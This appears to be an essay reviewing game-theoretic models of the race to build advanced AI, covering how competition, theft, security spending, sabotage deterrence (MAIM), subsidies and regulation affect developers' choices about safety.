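*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early model that later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level that it can't change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to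 one another. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins and chooses

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead over the second team. (If the lead is larger than e, it chooses full safety.) Suppose the lead is 0.3, enmity is 0.6 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. The second team could draw level only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to cut further.

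The model does not include spending on security, but theft would affect its results by shrinking the lead. If a spy gave the second team half of the leader's advantage, the lead would fall to 0.15, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.25, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%.

Now suppose the leader starts 0.5 ahead and gives up part of that lead, d, for defense. A spy passes on a fraction 0.05/(d + 0.05) of the remaining lead. With d at 0.02, the leader keeps a lead of about 0.14 and chooses a safety of 23%. The best d is about 0.12, at which the leader keeps a lead of 0.27 and chooses a safety of 45%. Slowing down for defense makes the winner safer here because the defense saves more of the lead than it uses up.

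Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability. It is 33% if each team knows only its own and 42% if both teams know both. At low enmity, the risk can instead be higher when each team knows only its own capability than when both know both. A spy who only read progress reports could therefore make such a race more dangerous, even without stealing any technology.

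### Choosing speed

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or accelerated pace for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

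With A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.2 and c = 10, a country can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 42 |
| Accelerate | 78 | 60 |

Accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and each gets 60 instead of the 70 they would get if both stayed at baseline. This happens whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B), a country's gain from better odds of being first, is greater than c. In the example, that gain is 18. If c were 30, accelerating alone would yield only 58, and both countries could stay at baseline as long as each trusted the other to do the same.

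In a version with many rounds, restraint also depends on what countries gain while they wait. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and each country sticks to one strategy. With the numbers in the table, restraint then holds only if baseline yields about 0.9 units more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance of arrival is 50%, baseline has to yield 8 units more per round.

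Accelerating means taking resources away from risk mitigation, which might include security, but the model has no separate defense budget and neither country steals. Adding theft has a surprising effect. If the loser could steal enough to raise B from 40 to 80, accelerating alone would pay 86 and mutual restraint 90, so the dilemma would disappear. Security that prevented the theft would bring it back. (This assumes that theft doesn't also raise the shared danger, which it would if the thief were careless.)

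*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change the speed of their AI development at any time. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the better AI is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study is a race at full speed. When the risk is high, the leader pauses to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

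Suppose joint development at full speed raises each firm's profits by 10% a year, safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI can, and the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety knowledge. Both firms then do better by keeping AI in pace with safety knowledge if the risk is above 5% a year. They may still race, because each also wants to get ahead of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for a while, since a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance was safest. Their teams choose once and can't react, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back only because each can see whether the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no defense budget. If they did, it would matter whether they spent it on protecting the weights from theft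 or on hiding how capable their models were. A firm could protect its weights and still let inspectors measure its progress.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to modeling how a lab divides a budget. Each lab splits its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, with no share for security. In the illustrative scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to serve them jointly. Most of the difference comes from the contest to be first, and the rest from each lab counting only its own share of the danger it adds.

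Gan shows that if every lab published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace they would choose jointly, because none could get ahead. Security does the reverse by letting a lab keep its findings to itself, which makes getting ahead more rewarding.

Protection against theft therefore favors safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model and speed in the others. The effect depends largely on when the protection is introduced. A developer that is already ahead can use its protected lead to take more care, while developers who are still level have more reason to race if the winner can keep its work to itself. Theft is also a poor substitute for publication, because the thief doesn't share what it learns.

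### Choosing sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) centers on attack. In its model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

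Root's abstract mentions sabotage and preemption but not spending on defense, which could change the outcome. In an illustration with payoffs that are not Root's, each country gets 100 if both cooperate. A country that sabotages its rival spends 10, gains 30 from weakening it, and reduces the rival's payoff by 40. Each country is 20 better off sabotaging whatever the other does, but if both do, each gets only 80. Suppose that each can first spend 10 on a visible defense that blocks three-quarters of the effect of sabotage. A saboteur would then spend 10 to gain 7.5, so neither country sabotages the other, and each ends with 90.

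Some models of AI security have a defense budget but no race. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who divides money between finding flaws in an AI system before attackers do and repairing the damage afterward. The attacker sees how the money is divided, then decides how hard to search for flaws. Depending on costs, the defender does best to fund both, one or neither. Fast repair can be valuable even if it doesn't make a break-in less likely, because it shortens the time an attacker controls the system, as when someone hijacks an AI assistant. Repair doesn't help once a thief has copied the model's weights, so a developer worried about theft should put more into prevention than one worried about hijacking.

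According to *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), when both sides invest in AI, a defender that deploys more AI also increases what an attacker can gain from AI that wears those defenses down. Adding defense to a race model could therefore raise spending on attack as well, at least until the defense is strong enough to deter it.

### Secure first or move fast first

The case for putting security first is that without it, rivals can copy the leader's advances. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses this argument against racing ahead with little oversight, and cites *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a foreign power obtains a leading model's weights and races to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. If copying always brings a rival to at least a fifth of the leader's level, the leader can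 never be more than five times ahead, however fast it advances.

Security can't protect a lead that a rival would close through its own work. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. If they were right, perfect security would have protected a lead of about six months.

Those who favor moving fast reply that security slows development, and that delay matters most near the end of the race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing before rejecting it. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is possible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who owns it, and that rivals are racing too. They also argue that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race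 and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could even make relations between the powers more stable.

Once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival can close. A developer that accepted weeks of delay to improve its security might then lose the lead that the security was meant to protect.

Gan's scenario allows a rough estimate of how much security rules would slow a developer. If the rules made research 10% less productive throughout, the 18 months would become about 19.2, and a developer with a six-month lead would keep 4.8 months of it. If the rules also cut the chance of a theft that wipes out the lead from 50% to 20%, the expected lead would rise from 3 months to 3.8. If they cut the chance only to 40%, the expected lead would fall to 2.9 months, and the developer would have done better without them.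 On these numbers, whether the rules help the developer depends on whether they work against the attackers who matter, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about that.

A rival that steals a model able to do AI research can also automate its own research if it has enough computing power. Theft therefore does the most harm just when speed seems most valuable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more directly against the case for racing. In the racers' view, a country gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does, so it should race whatever the other does. They reply that these payoffs leave out dangers that would fall on the winner too, including preventive war and loss of control. If such dangers brought the value of racing alone below 3, a country that expected restraint from its rival would do better to hold back. They accept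 that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but a country can influence whether its opponent does. A country that trusts its defenses can also wait for evidence about its rival without expecting to lose what it has.

### Staying vulnerable on purpose

Locks and encryption threatened nobody in the models that separate defense from attack, but they might if they protected a bid to dominate the world. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is about AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They expect no great power to stand by while a rival builds such AI alone. Other powers would spy on the project, then disrupt its training runs, and might eventually bomb its data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

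Deterrence in this scheme requires each side's projects to stay vulnerable to attack, so Hendrycks and colleagues consider it unwise to harden them against a rival state. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither would feel safe striking first. They still want strong information security against terrorists and other rogue actors.

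It is hard to protect a project from thieves while leaving it open to sabotage by rival states. A network with no outside connection keeps out both criminal gangs and intelligence services, at least until the services find another way in. A developer could protect its weights against copying and leave its buildings exposed to missiles, since large data centers are hard to hide or bury. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects can resist cyberattacks, deterrence rests on missile strikes and becomes less stable. A state that can't quietly corrupt a training run has to either do nothing or take a step close to war.

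Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that an owner loses about as much by stopping a project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose a project costs 10, success is worth 100, and sabotage works 80% of the time. The project is still worth 20 − 10 = 10 on average. To deter it, sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time or do harm beyond the loss of the project. If spending another 10 on hardening cut the sabotage success rate to 50%, the project would be worth 50 − 20 = 30. Countries will therefore want to harden their projects unless their rivals treat hardening itself as a reason to attack.

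Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threats can be useful without stopping every bid. A country that hardens its projects has less left for research, so a threat slows its progress even if nobody carries out the threat. If the country keeps hardening while refusing inspections, its rivals learn what it intends. This answer works only if hardening takes a lot of resources. If AI greatly reduces the resources needed for defense, a country could harden its projects without giving up much research, and many would do so for ordinary reasons such as protection against crime. Rivals would then learn much less about its intentions.

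The comparison with nuclear weapons is another point of dispute. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D] / π

where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, victory must be worth 1,020 if π is one half and 9,100 if it is one tenth. The winner of an AGI race would face no such retaliation, because in this model it dominates the loser completely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM never relied on retaliation. Its sabotage comes before the race is won, and it can discourage a project even if nobody knows who was responsible. They think it resembles the American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear program more than it resembles the Cold War.

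To sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, a side must know how close the project is to success. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this among the conditions for stability, since each side must be able to see the other's projects as well as reach them. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that they can see them well enough. Counts of chips and data centers miss better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when its cheaply trained model surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come too suddenly and in too many places for spies to follow, and the spying may look like theft or turn into it.

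False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid for dominance in any year, and a spy agency detects 90% of bids but raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A government that waited for confirmation might act too late, and Arnold fears that each side would attack early because it expected the other to.

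Hendrycks and Khoja expect a takeoff driven by AI research to last months or years, which would leave time to check. They also argue that inspections and agreed limits can reduce mistakes, and that the race creates the danger of attacks based on bad information, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. The last point is fair, but it doesn't show that staying vulnerable helps. In the false-alarm example, a hardened project would survive a mistaken attack, and its owner would have less reason to strike first out of fear.

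A mistaken attack on a data center might escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. They describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States hardens its projects, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits. Hiding progress seems the most dangerous of the three measures, because a rival that can't tell how far a project has gone may assume it is further along than it is.

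Researchers at RAND have proposed relying less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr considers the threat of sabotage not credible and prefers mutual restraint and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advanced AI, whoever builds it first. This spending protects hospitals, power grids and armed forces instead of the AI project. It threatens a rival less than a hardened data center does, and remains useful if the project fails or someone steals the model.

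### The developer's loss and the country's

The arguments about MAIM treat a country and its AI developers as one party. But a company has its own budget and bears only part of the harm when a foreign state steals its model. The company may lose some customers, while the rest of the country loses part of a military or economic lead and everyone is exposed to whatever the thief does with the model.

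Suppose a theft would cost the country, including the developer, a total of $4 billion. If the developer spends d million dollars on security, the chance of theft is 100/(100 + d). The developer adds security until the last dollar spent reduces its own expected loss by one dollar.

| Share of the loss the developer bears | Security spending | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $532 million | 16% |
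| 25% | $216 million | 32% |
| 10% | $100 million | 50% |

A developer that bears a quarter of the loss from theft spends about 40% as much on security as would be best for the country. It saves $316 million, but the country's expected loss from theft rises by $632 million.

A company may also spend more on security than its country's interest justifies. It may spend heavily to keep its methods from a domestic competitor, although the country loses little, and may even gain, when the competitor learns them. A government that wants more security should therefore ask what each measure protects against. Limits on what departing employees may tell their next employer, for example, might do little against a foreign intelligence service.

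A country's interests also differ from the world's. A government counts a rival's gain from stolen work as a loss, while a company mostly cares about its own sales. The government may therefore want protection against copying even when its companies see little harm in being copied. It may also want to attack other countries' projects, which makes attacks on its own more likely. The companies would then need more defense because of a policy they didn't choose.

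### Subsidies, standards and government protection

A government could pay part of a developer's security costs. If the developer in the table bears a quarter of the loss, a subsidy of 75 cents for each dollar spent on security would lead it to spend the full $532 million, of which the government would pay $399 million. A flat grant wouldn't work as well, because a developer given $200 million for security could cut its own spending to $16 million and be no better protected than before. The government would also have to decide what counts as security, since a new server may be used for both research and protection.

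General support for AI companies is a much less precise tool. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their effort between performance and safety. In the model, subsidizing computing power for a much more safety-conscious developer usually makes the race safer, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes it less safe. The model doesn't include theft, but subsidized computing power could have a similar drawback for security, because it would raise the value of what the developer has to protect without giving the developer any more reason to protect it.

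Governments can instead require a minimum level of security. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the facilities that hold them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law specifies how strong an attacker the defenses must stop, so a developer could comply and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

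A company that obeys a mandatory standard doesn't fall behind its domestic competitors, because they must obey it too. But foreign developers can ignore it, and a single level of defense may be wrong for some companies. In Duffy and Kim's experiment, the person who set defense for everyone needed about ten rounds to find the level that deterred predators. A regulator would have fewer chances to adjust the level, and would get much less feedback because some thefts go unnoticed.

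Voluntary agreements avoid some of these problems but are easier to break. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and concludes that it won't slow the race. If the audits covered security, they could still help deter theft by showing outsiders that a developer's defenses are strong.

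Only a government can provide some kinds of protection, such as collecting intelligence on foreign spies and threatening to punish a state that steals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's warning that stopping a determined state may be impossible without government help. The paper examines the fullest form of government involvement, a single AGI project under US government control, but does not recommend it. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress had called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

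A government project would bear more of the national loss from theft, so it would have less reason to underspend on preventing it. But it would gather the most valuable work in one place, and rival states would probably see it as the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than the present system does. The plan includes preparations for theft of the model weights, threats of military action, and stopping the project if it proves too dangerous.

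A government could offer intelligence, background checks and protection for data centers and leave development to the companies. That would close part of the gap between private and national incentives with less concentration of power. But a company that expects the government to stop foreign spies might cut its own defenses, as in the flat grant example, so the help would work best with minimum security requirements.

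### Security and safety research

Security and safety research both draw on a lab's computing power. At full speed in Gan's scenario, a lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Suppose security needs 2 percentage points. Taking them from capability research lengthens the 18 months by about a week. Taking them from safety research makes safety knowledge grow 11% more slowly, so the lab needs an extra 2.3 months to learn as much. Taking them from customers slows neither kind of research but reduces revenue. A lab that cares about safety should therefore take the computing power for security from capability research or customers rather than from safety research.

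People may be harder to divide between security and safety research than computing power is, because the same engineers can often build secure systems or tools for safety research. Restricting access to a model's weights also slows the researchers who study its behavior, and outside safety researchers would probably lose access first.

Testing whether a model's safeguards can withstand attack is both safety research and security work, and Majumdar and Chavan estimate how long it might take. If there are 1,000 ways around the safeguards, and each round of testing has at least a 5% chance of finding each one that remains, then 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of finding and fixing them all, provided that later updates don't undo the repairs. If new capabilities keep opening up new attacks, the work may never be complete.

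Security may improve safety mostly by giving the leading developer time. A developer that is six months ahead can use some of those months for tests or a pause, but only if nobody can copy its model in the meantime. It may instead use them to extend its lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses them for safety because it would lose everything it hoped to win if a disaster occurred.

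In Gan's scenario, time matters far more than the size of the safety budget. Racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each lab to put a quarter of its computing power into safety lowers this to 54%, while the common rule that stretches 18 months to 69 lowers it to 4%. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including the 75%, so the comparison is more informative than any single figure. A slowdown that long would also give thieves almost four times as long to break in, and a rival outside the agreement could copy the labs' work and continue at full speed.
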